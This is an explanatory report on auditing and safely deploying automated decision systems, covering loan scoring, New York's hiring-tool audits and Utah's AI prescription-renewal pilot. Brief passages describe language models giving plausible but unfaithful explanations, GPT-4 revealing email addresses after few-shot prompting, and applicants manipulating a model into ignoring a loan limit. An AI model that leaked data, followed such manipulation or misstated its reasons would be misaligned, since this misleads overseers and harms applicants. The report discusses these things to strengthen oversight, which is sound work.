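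Bowen wrote in a report that the company had known about the error since at least October 2004 (quoted in Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes*, 2009). She withdrew approval of that version in March 2009. At a hearing that month, Premier's representative testified that later versions still let operators delete ballots without leaving a log entry, according to VotersUnite's *Elections company could face more problems*.

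A hash chain would not have helped, because the software never wrote the missing entry and the chain would still have matched. The county needed a count from a source that the software didn't control. The loan programme can make a similar check by comparing its log with the applications that arrive at its front desk. If the desk received 1,204 applications in March and the log contains 1,197 decisions, with none pending, someone has to find out what happened to the other seven.

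### Agents and vendors' language models

The loan tool is a fixed formula that turns a few numbers into one. The actions of an AI agent, which takes a series of steps by itself, are harder to reconstruct. Suppose the programme replaces the tool with an agent built on a vendor's language model. The agent reads the application, fetches the credit file, searches the web for the bakery's address and writes a recommendation.

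The record now has to include the programme's standing instructions to the model, the officer's request, and every tool call. A tool call is any use the agent makes of other software, and the record has to show what the agent asked for and what came back. Web pages change, so the programme should save a copy of what the agent read as well as the address. If the agent passed part of the work to another agent, the record needs that exchange too. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) observes that the major AI regulations predate the deployment of AI as agents. A deployer who logs only what a rule spells out may therefore miss these steps.

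Rerunning the case also proves less than before. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application may be refused on one run and approved on the next. Kang and colleagues list this among the obstacles to auditing. An auditor can still run the baker's application 100 times with the false debt and 100 times without it. If the agent recommends refusal in 97 runs with the debt and 4 without it, the debt almost certainly mattered. If the figures are 55 and 48, the auditor has found that the decision was close to random.

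This works only if the auditor can use the same model. A vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a log that records only the name would not show the change. So the programme should ask for a dated version and record its exact identifier. It should also record settings such as the one that controls randomness, since changing them can alter the answers even if the model stays the same.

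The agent's own explanation belongs in the record but is weak evidence of why it reached its recommendation. A language model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so it can give a plausible reason that had little effect on the result. Suppose the agent wrote that it recommended refusal because the baker had no business experience. The auditor can add five years of experience to the application and run it again several times. If the agent still recommends refusal nearly every time, the stated reason was probably not decisive. Such tests are easy to run, but they examine one reason at a time, so they can miss a reason that mattered if another factor was also enough to cause a refusal.

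### How long to keep logs, and what to put in the contract

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its performance in use. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as credit tools, must decide what to log based on the general purposes above.

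Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these duties also start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring.

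Keeping logs for six months would not have been enough for the baker, who complained after eight. An annual auditor would also find half the year's logs gone. A sensible deployer would keep logs for at least as long as an applicant can appeal or sue, and longer if people tend to discover the harm late.

The words "under their control" also matter because, when the model runs on a vendor's computers, the vendor may hold the most useful logs. The deployer can then give an auditor only what its contract lets it obtain. Canada's federal government addresses this in its purchasing terms. Under the 2023 text of its directive, a department that uses proprietary software must receive and safeguard every released version. The government keeps the right to test each version, or have outsiders test it, for an audit, an investigation or a court case, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

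That suits software that a department can store on its own machines. The vendor of a large language model may refuse to hand over the model, so the deployer needs the nearest equivalent in the contract:

- a fixed, dated version, and notice before the vendor changes or withdraws it
- access to the old version for long enough to deal with complaints about it
- complete logs that the deployer can export and read without the vendor's software
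- permission to run its own test cases and to share the results with auditors and regulators

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) gives employers similar advice about hiring tools, including asking the vendor for notice of changes and help with audits. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get all this. If the vendor won't promise even a fixed version, the deployer should treat each unexplained change in the system's behaviour as a possible new version and retest the system.

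### Who does the audit and how much they can see

An organisation's own auditors can usually start quickly and see everything, but their careers depend on the people whose work they examine. A contracted auditor comes from outside, but the client chooses and pays the firm, agrees the scope, and may hire another firm after a harsh report. A regulator doesn't need the organisation's goodwill and may be able to compel answers, but it may have no staff who understand the software, as New York City found.

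An auditor's findings also depend on access. With access to outputs only, the auditor can submit invented loan applications and compare the scores. If two applications differ only in postcode and get very different scores, the auditor has found a problem, but the tests may miss problems in combinations nobody thought to try. With access to the model and its training data, the auditor can see which inputs the model uses and look for the cause of the difference. In either case, the auditor also needs the decision logs, including what the officers did with the scores, to find out what happened to real applicants.

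Tests of outputs can still find a lot if the auditor tries hard enough to make the model fail. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, illustrate this with published results on GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the text they gave the model and checked whether it would reveal them. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when testers simply asked, in 51% after they showed it one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after three. An auditor who ran only the first test would have passed the model, and one who reported only the 45% average would have concealed how sharply the rate rose once the model was shown examples.

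Rules that require an audit often leave open how it should be done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules on hiring tools leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

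### What New York City's mandatory audits achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether compulsory audits work. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants in the city must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, and can face a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

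The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

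For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers and found only 18 reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that only 267 of these employers had open jobs in the city at the time, and that the students found 14 audits among them. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions. The phrase "principal basis" in the American federal rules leaves similar room for judgment.

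Employers may also have withheld bad results. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise employers that publishing no audit is less risky than publishing one that a rejected candidate could use in court. The study has no direct evidence that lawyers gave this advice, but it would help explain why the published ratios were mostly favourable.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The audits were often too thin for a reader to judge the tool:

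- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.
- 86% didn't give the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.
- 62% didn't identify the job.
- 16% of the reports relied on test data rather than records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the scores at random.

The missing data can change the result. Suppose that in the example above another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio rises to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it puts all the missing people in one group. When the researchers assumed the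 missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Even a complete audit might have been a poor guide to how the tool treated applicants at the employer that posted it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Several employers' reports on one vendor's tools had many identical figures. But the employers may set different cut-off scores, and a tool that treats groups similarly at one cut-off may not at another.

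The audits also failed as a record of changes over time. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the old web address, overwriting the previous year's report. The reports often had no version number, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants had. As a result, the published audits can't show whether the law made any hiring tool fairer.

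The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also judged possible violations without consulting the city's technology office. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

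Enforcement may improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to list their automated hiring tools now.

### Privacy, cost and paperwork

Detailed logs are a privacy risk. The baker's record contains her income, her savings and a debt she never had, and a thief or a curious employee could read all of it. The programme can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, storing the key that links them elsewhere, and logging who opens each record. It can also keep personal data out of the hash chain by including only a hash of the data combined with a secret random number. The random number stops anyone from guessing the data by trying likely values. When the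 retention period ends, the programme deletes the data and the number, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

Collecting less data also makes audits harder. An auditor can't compare how a tool treats racial groups if nobody recorded the applicants' race, and most of the New York audits lacked this information for at least some applicants. Letting applicants choose whether to provide it and keeping it from the people who make the decisions is a reasonable compromise, although those who decline to answer may differ from those who don't.

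Storage is a minor expense for a tool like the loan scorer. At ten kilobytes per decision, 100,000 decisions a year fill one gigabyte. An agent's records, with copies of everything it read, may be hundreds of times larger. People's time costs more than storage. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, largely because employers published them in different places and formats. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register and a standard format, which would remove much of that work. Full records of every decision would probably still not be worth the effort for a low-risk system in Titus's green zone.

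Nobody reads most logs. In Humboldt, the ones officials examined were "'Greek' to anyone other than a computer programmer", a state official said in the North Coast Journal. To catch unreadable logs early, someone from outside the loan team could pick ten refusals each month and try to reconstruct them. If that person needs the vendor's help to understand an entry, the programme should fix the log before a real complaint arrives. This drill checks only whether the records are usable, so the programme would still have to monitor results.

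The most serious objection is that audits certify paperwork, and the New York evidence supports it. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A company with such a report may be worse supervised than one without, because its managers and customers think someone has checked the tool.

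One response is to broaden the audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for the New York law that examine governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios. Such audits could reveal that nobody is responsible for a tool, but they could also give the auditor more documents to approve. A better safeguard is to have the auditor, rather than the client, choose which decisions to examine. The auditor would then try to reconstruct those decisions from the logs and publish how many attempts failed. Clients would find it much harder to pass this test just by writing a good policy.

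Connecticut's legislators chose not to require bias audits, which spares employers from paying for poor ones. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants when an automated tool is a substantial factor in a decision, what data it uses and where the data comes from. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test anyway. However, the final version of the law dropped a duty to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, so a rejected applicant may know which tool assessed her without being able to tell whether it counted someone else's debt against her.

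## Releasing the system in stages

Releasing a system in stages keeps the number of wrong decisions small. The deployer tests the system on past data, then runs a silent trial, then lets a few members of staff use it under supervision. After that, the deployer releases it within limits, and later to everyone. A stage gate separates each step from the next.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who bears the risk | What the gate should require |
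|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | Whether the tool works on the deployer's own records | Nobody, apart from the privacy risk | A minimum accuracy, overall and for each group |
| Silent trial | Whether it still works on live data | Nobody directly | The same accuracy on new cases, and few failed inputs |
| Supervised pilot | What staff do with the output | A few people, with a check on each decision | An upper limit on serious errors |
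| Limited release | Errors under normal working conditions | People within the limits | The same error limit for each new type of user or case |
| Wide release | Rare errors and effects of scale | Everyone | Conditions for keeping the system in use, and a review date |

The deployer should write each gate before it sees the results, because people who have worked on a project for a year can usually find reasons to call its results good enough. For the loan tool, the gate between the supervised pilot and the limited release might look like this:

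- The pilot has run for eight weeks and covered at least 400 applications.
- The tool has passed a statistical test for serious errors. An error is serious if the tool recommends refusing someone whom two experienced officers, working without the score, would both approve.
- Missing data stopped the tool in fewer than 2% of cases.
- The head of lending has signed, and the head of complaints has not objected.

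The programme also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure, such as a return to silent running. A gate that requires only "satisfactory performance" is useless, because nobody can show that a tool has failed it.

### Tests on past data

Testing a system on past data takes few resources, and a wrong answer harms nobody. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how one bank tested new models for lending to medium-sized companies. Its risk team ran 100 existing client files through the model, and the managers who knew those clients compared its recommendations with their own. Where they differed, the model's developers investigated whether it had found something real or had fitted to quirks in the data. The bank approved the model once its recommendations matched the managers' often enough and the bank understood the remaining differences.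 The article doesn't give the rate of agreement the bank required.

Agreement with experts is a weak standard if the experts are wrong too. The bank could also check the model against actual repayments, but only for companies it had lent to.

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared the antibiotics a language model recommended for 493 past hospital admissions with those the doctors had prescribed. The model followed the study's prescribing rules more closely. But its recommendations didn't guide any patient's treatment, so nobody knows whether following them would have helped patients recover faster. The study recommends a silent trial next, then a trial in which people supervise the model.

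Past cases also tend to be ordinary. A tester can invent harder ones, and this is easiest to do at this stage. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* recommends questioning a model about patients for whom the medical guidelines are unclear, because models differ most on these patients and a silent trial may not single them out. For the loan tool, the equivalent would be applicants just above and below the refusal threshold.

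### Silent trials

A tool that did well on past data can fail completely on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. On past images, the model had a 0.90 chance of ranking a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen unblocked one, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

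From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. Its score fell to 0.50, and it labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked.

The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored about 0.91. A doctor looking at the PNG and JPEG versions of a scan might not have noticed any difference, and without the silent trial the hospital could have sent many healthy infants for invasive tests.

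In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong results on past data often did not last. They also cite a review that found no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. Hospitals therefore design their own trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, silently ran a model that predicts length of stay for six months and 1,052 admissions. A British trial of software that reads chest X-rays, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used the silent stage to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

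A silent trial can create a dilemma. If the X-ray software flags a probable tumour that the radiologist missed, the researchers know something that could save the patient. The trial plan should set out who reviews such cases, how soon, and when that person must tell the doctor.

A silent trial can't show what people will do with a system's output, because nobody acts on it. *From model failure to system harm* reports that reviewers in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics found that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations. In 67 of those 115, the advice appeared in the final notes. A silent trial could have revealed the harmful advice, but not how often it ended up in the notes.

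### How many clean cases are enough

A tool may still make serious errors even if reviewers find none in a pilot. If it makes one in every 200 cases on average, it will more often than not get through 100 independent cases without a serious error.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

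(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. 300 clean cases show only that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. At 1,000 decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about one serious error a day. To show that the tool makes fewer than one a year, the programme would need more than a million clean cases, which would take three years at full volume. Even perfect agreement on the bank's 100 files would have been compatible with an error rate of 3%.

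A single error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With one serious error in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewers catch every serious error and the cases are independent. If the reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If a credit bureau sends bad data for a week, that week's 300 applications are closer to one test than to 300.

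The bound also applies only to the mix of people in the sample. If one applicant in ten belongs to a minority group, 3,000 clean cases include 300 from that group, and the bound for them is 1%. In the second Toronto trial, the model caught every blocked kidney among the girls, but there were only six. For samples that small, the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of blocked kidneys the model would miss in girls.

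### Looking at the results more than once

A team that keeps checking until the results look good will eventually pass a bad tool. Suppose a tool passes the gate if it handles 300 cases in a month without a serious error, and its true rate of serious errors is 1%. It has a 4.9% chance of passing in any given month. If the team can try again every month, the chance of passing at least once in a year is 1 − 0.951¹², or 45%.

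A sequential test lets the team look after every case without inflating this risk. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War. To use it, the loan programme first chooses two error rates, say 1% as unacceptable and 0.2% as acceptable. The tool starts with a score of 1, which changes after each case:

- After a clean case, multiply the score by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008, because a clean case is slightly more likely from the better tool.
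- After a serious error, multiply it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2.

The tool passes if its score reaches 20. A tool with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching that score, however often the team checks it. A tool that makes no errors passes after 373 cases instead of 300, and it needs another 200 clean cases for each error it makes. The programme can also use the score to stop early, for instance if it falls below 1/20, which would happen after two serious errors in the first 20 cases.

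The team must not change the two rates or the definition of a serious error partway through, because that would be another way of retrying until the tool passes.

### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

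The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company test a product under supervision and may relax some rules for it. Utah relaxed parts of its licensing and telehealth rules for 12 months, and either side can end the agreement at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

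| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is a sensible order, but the requirements for moving from one phase to the next are weak. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI has to reach. A phase ends after a set number of patients, whatever the results, unless the state steps in.

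If all 250 patients in the first phase went without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.24%. In the third phase, the reviews would add evidence slowly. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and one of them was seriously wrong, doctors who checked 5–10% of renewals would come across such an error once every 10 to 20 months on average.

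Most of the evidence from before the pilot came from diagnosing new complaints, which has little in common with noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That figure favors the AI, because a renewal counts as appropriate even if one doctor had doubts. But doctors also disagree with each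 other, so 100% is not a reasonable expectation.

The reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and the company said it could adjust the system to approve more. An adjusted system would need a new count of clean cases, at least for the kinds of request it newly approves.

All the reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judge each case on the information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and the doctor may make the same mistake and record it as agreement. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

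According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement requires doctors to check every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check of only 10%. At 10%, doctors would have reviewed only about 350 patients by the end of that phase, and the best possible bound would be 0.86% instead of 0.24%.

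The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which regulates the state's doctors, complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and later formed a joint working group with the board. It would have been useful to ask the board's members before the launch what error rate they could accept.

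In October, Utah expanded the programme, adding outside evaluators and pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Outside evaluators should make the results easier to trust if they can see the individual cases and publish what they find.

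Britain has comparable schemes. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with customers or in markets. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, started its AI Airlock in 2024 to work out with manufacturers what evidence medical AI should need. These schemes let regulators learn about a product before it has thousands of users. But a regulator that has promoted a sandbox may be reluctant to announce that a product in it has failed, which is another reason to write the gates in advance.

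### Limited release and access controls

In a limited release, the deployer no longer checks every decision before it takes effect. Access controls then provide much of the protection by restricting what the system can act on. The loan programme could let trained officers in two branches use the tool for loans of up to $10,000 to applicants with a complete credit file. It could also cap the total the tool may approve in a day, so that a fault on a busy day costs thousands of dollars rather than millions.

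For infrastructure, the limits set which equipment the AI can control and by how much. Suppose a water company wants AI to run its pumps. At first the software only reads the sensors and makes suggestions. Later it is allowed to change pump speeds at one station by up to 5%, and a separate controller that the AI can't alter blocks any larger change. The company then adds stations one at a time, leaving those with no backup supply until last.

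The limit should be enforced outside the AI system. A clever applicant may get a language model to ignore an instruction never to approve loans above $10,000, so the payment system should reject larger loans itself. Utah's pilot supports this advice. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, but the state reported that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

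Utah also limits the system to 192 drugs, and the company left all injectables off the list. The list still puts drugs with very different risks in the same phase. It includes vitamin E as well as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also disturb the heart's rhythm. A more careful release would start with the safer drugs and require a separate count of clean cases for the dangerous ones.

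Tight limits produce evidence only about the cases inside them. Three thousand clean decisions on small loans to people with complete files are weak evidence of how the system will handle a $100,000 loan to someone with no credit history. When the programme raises the limit, it should treat the larger loans as a new pilot.

The size of each step matters too. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, a hospital tested a language model with 28 doctors for a month and then released it across the hospital, where 1,028 people used it. The study measured adoption (64% of the pilot doctors used the tool every day) but not what happened to patients. A hospital can use adoption figures to decide whether to pay for more licences, but not to judge whether the tool is accurate.

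### What stages miss

Some harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model that a hospital in Amsterdam runs silently every morning to estimate whether heart patients will die or need unplanned admission within two years. Nobody can fully check each morning's predictions until two years later. Loans have the same problem, because a borrower may pay for 18 months and then default. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For loans, this could be a missed payment in the first three months. This works only as long as early missed payments predict defaults.

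Pilot sites may also differ from later ones. A hospital that volunteers for a pilot probably has keen staff and good computers. The Toronto model failed inside a single hospital because of a file format, so a second hospital with different scanners has even more reason to test it again. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. Each new site could run its own short silent trial, which costs much less than repeating the whole sequence.

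Other problems appear only at scale. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose fraud-detection model made sound predictions, but whose alerts went to the wrong team or stayed open because nobody was responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about unconfirmed alerts. A pilot in one team would have had few such handoffs, so it could easily have missed the problem.

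Systems at different firms can also affect each other. The Bank of England has warned that AI trading agents could amplify a market shock or coordinate without anyone noticing. A firm can't test this in a pilot because it doesn't control its competitors' agents, but regulators can simulate it. The European Central Bank's stress tests for cyber attacks map the links between banks, clearing houses and payment systems and simulate how a local failure would spread, though they cover only the links their designers have thought of.

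Wide release can even make an accurate tool look inaccurate. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. El Arab and colleagues cite a study of this effect, in which successful models seemed to get worse after release. To avoid withdrawing a tool that works, a hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients without it.

### The cost of waiting

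Delay also harms people if the system works. If Ashour and colleagues' projection for AI-assisted triage is right, a group of hospitals with 100,000 visits a year that spends six months on a pilot will miss 60 to 190 critical illnesses that the tool would have caught.

The argument depends on knowing that the tool works, which the pilot is supposed to test. The first version of Epic's sepsis model also looked promising. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that difficulty getting prescriptions causes about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many deaths an AI that renews prescriptions would prevent.

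A hospital group often can't install a tool everywhere at once, so it can test the tool during the rollout without slowing it down. Suppose the vendor can equip three of 12 emergency departments every two months. The group draws lots for the order, and three departments start in each of January, March, May and July. Until July, the group can compare the departments that have the tool with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped rollout.

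A flu wave in March would worsen that month's results in every department, so the researchers have to compare departments within the same month. The comparison also ends in July, too early to detect harms that develop slowly. Drawing lots ignores need, so if one department has much longer delays than the others, it may be fairer to let it go first and accept slightly weaker evidence.

The Kenyan clinics show why a comparison is useful. Reviewers there found that the model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations and fully removed an existing risk in 8.0%. Nobody could tell from these two numbers whether patients were better or worse off. A later trial of 9,691 patients, which assigned whole groups at random, found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The researchers also reported no serious harm that they attributed to the model. The model may still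 have had an effect, but these results make a very large harm or a very large benefit over two weeks much less likely.

Such trials are feasible. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 of them, of which 70 had a positive main result. The true success rate is probably lower, since researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

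Utah's plan includes no comparison group, so even a flawless pilot won't show whether patients miss fewer doses. The first phase had only 250 places. If more people had applied, the state could have chosen participants by lottery and, with all applicants' consent, checked six months later whether those admitted had picked up more of their medicine than those turned away.

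## Deciding what people review and when

Once a system is in wide use, checking every decision may take more people than the deployer employs. The loan programme could have officers approve each decision before it takes effect, review a selected share, watch the system and step in when something goes wrong, or audit decisions afterwards. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a review of guidance for health care and software development, defines meaningful human control as having the knowledge, information, time and authority to intervene in substance under real working conditions. These requirements vary with the form of supervision.

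| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | Enough to read each file before the decision takes effect | The file as well as the score | Able to decide the case without the tool | To refuse without a manager's permission |
| Review a selected share | The same, for each selected case | The file, and the reason for selecting it | Able to judge unusual cases | To reverse the decision and question the selection rule |
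| Watch and intervene | Less than the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Live readings that don't come from the AI | Able to run the process by hand | To stop the system first and explain later |
| Audit afterwards | Before records and rights of appeal expire | Complete logs and real outcomes | Able to find patterns across many cases | To reopen decisions and suspend the system |

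An audit comes too late to protect the first people harmed. But an auditor looks at many decisions together, and can notice that the tool refuses applicants from one district twice as often as similar applicants from another. An officer who sees one file at a time can't notice that pattern, so most deployers will need audits as well as one of the other forms of review.

A programme can easily grant officers authority on paper but withhold it in practice. If an officer needs a manager's signature to overrule the tool but not to agree with it, the officer will probably agree in doubtful cases. The programme should require the same paperwork for both decisions.

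### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose the loan tool becomes a national system that handles 10,000 decisions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to read a file and reach a view:

10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours

333 hours ÷ 7 hours per shift = 47.6, so 48 reviewers

Those 48 people would spend their whole shift reviewing. If breaks, training and questions to colleagues take an hour of each shift, the programme needs 56 reviewers. If each reviewer works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, it has to employ 66.

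A team of exactly 48 also recovers slowly from a busy day. It can review 10,080 cases a day, so if 13,000 arrive on Monday, 2,920 are left over. On a normal day the team has room for only 80 extra cases, so clearing the backlog takes more than seven weeks, and managers will be tempted to ask for faster reviews.

With ten reviewers, each person gets 1,000 cases a day and has 25 seconds for each. The officer who refused the baker took twice as long and still missed the false debt. In 25 seconds a reviewer can read the score and perhaps one or two figures from the file, so they will usually follow the score. Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer who writes up ten disagreements a day, at five minutes each, has about 22 seconds for each of the other cases.

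Boredom makes this worse. If 3% of the tool's decisions are wrong, someone reviewing 1,000 of them has to stay alert through 970 sound decisions to catch the other 30. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), points out that automation often gives people work that depends on sustained vigilance, which people are known to be bad at.

The log could show a named person approving every decision even if reviewers had too little time to review them properly. To avoid mistaking those approvals for supervision, the programme should first decide how long a proper review takes, then calculate how many reviewers it needs. If it can't afford that many, it is better off reviewing fewer cases properly. Sharma and colleagues cite a similar warning from the World Health Organization that overburdened clinics can't be expected to provide meaningful oversight if they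 add AI without adjusting workloads.

### Choosing which cases to review

Ten reviewers can give two full minutes to 2,100 of the 10,000 cases. The programme then has to choose which ones.

A common rule is to have people review the cases in which the model is least confident. Suppose that 300 of the day's decisions are wrong, that 200 of those errors are among the 2,000 least confident decisions, and that reviewers catch 85% of the errors they see.

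| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 300 | 255 | 45 |
| The 2,000 least confident | 200 | 170 | 130 |
| 2,000 at random | 60 | 51 | 249 |

On these invented figures, selecting cases by confidence catches two-thirds as many errors as full review, with about a fifth of the work. But 100 errors made with high confidence go unreviewed, and they may share a cause. A model's confidence depends on the data it receives, and it cannot detect that a debt in the credit file belongs to someone else. If the debt is large enough, the model classes the application as a clear refusal, so no reviewer sees it.

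The ten reviewers have time for another 100 cases a day, which they should draw at random from the model's confident decisions. Over 20 working days, this sample would contain about 25 errors, enough to estimate how often the model is confidently wrong and perhaps to notice that several errors came from the same credit bureau.

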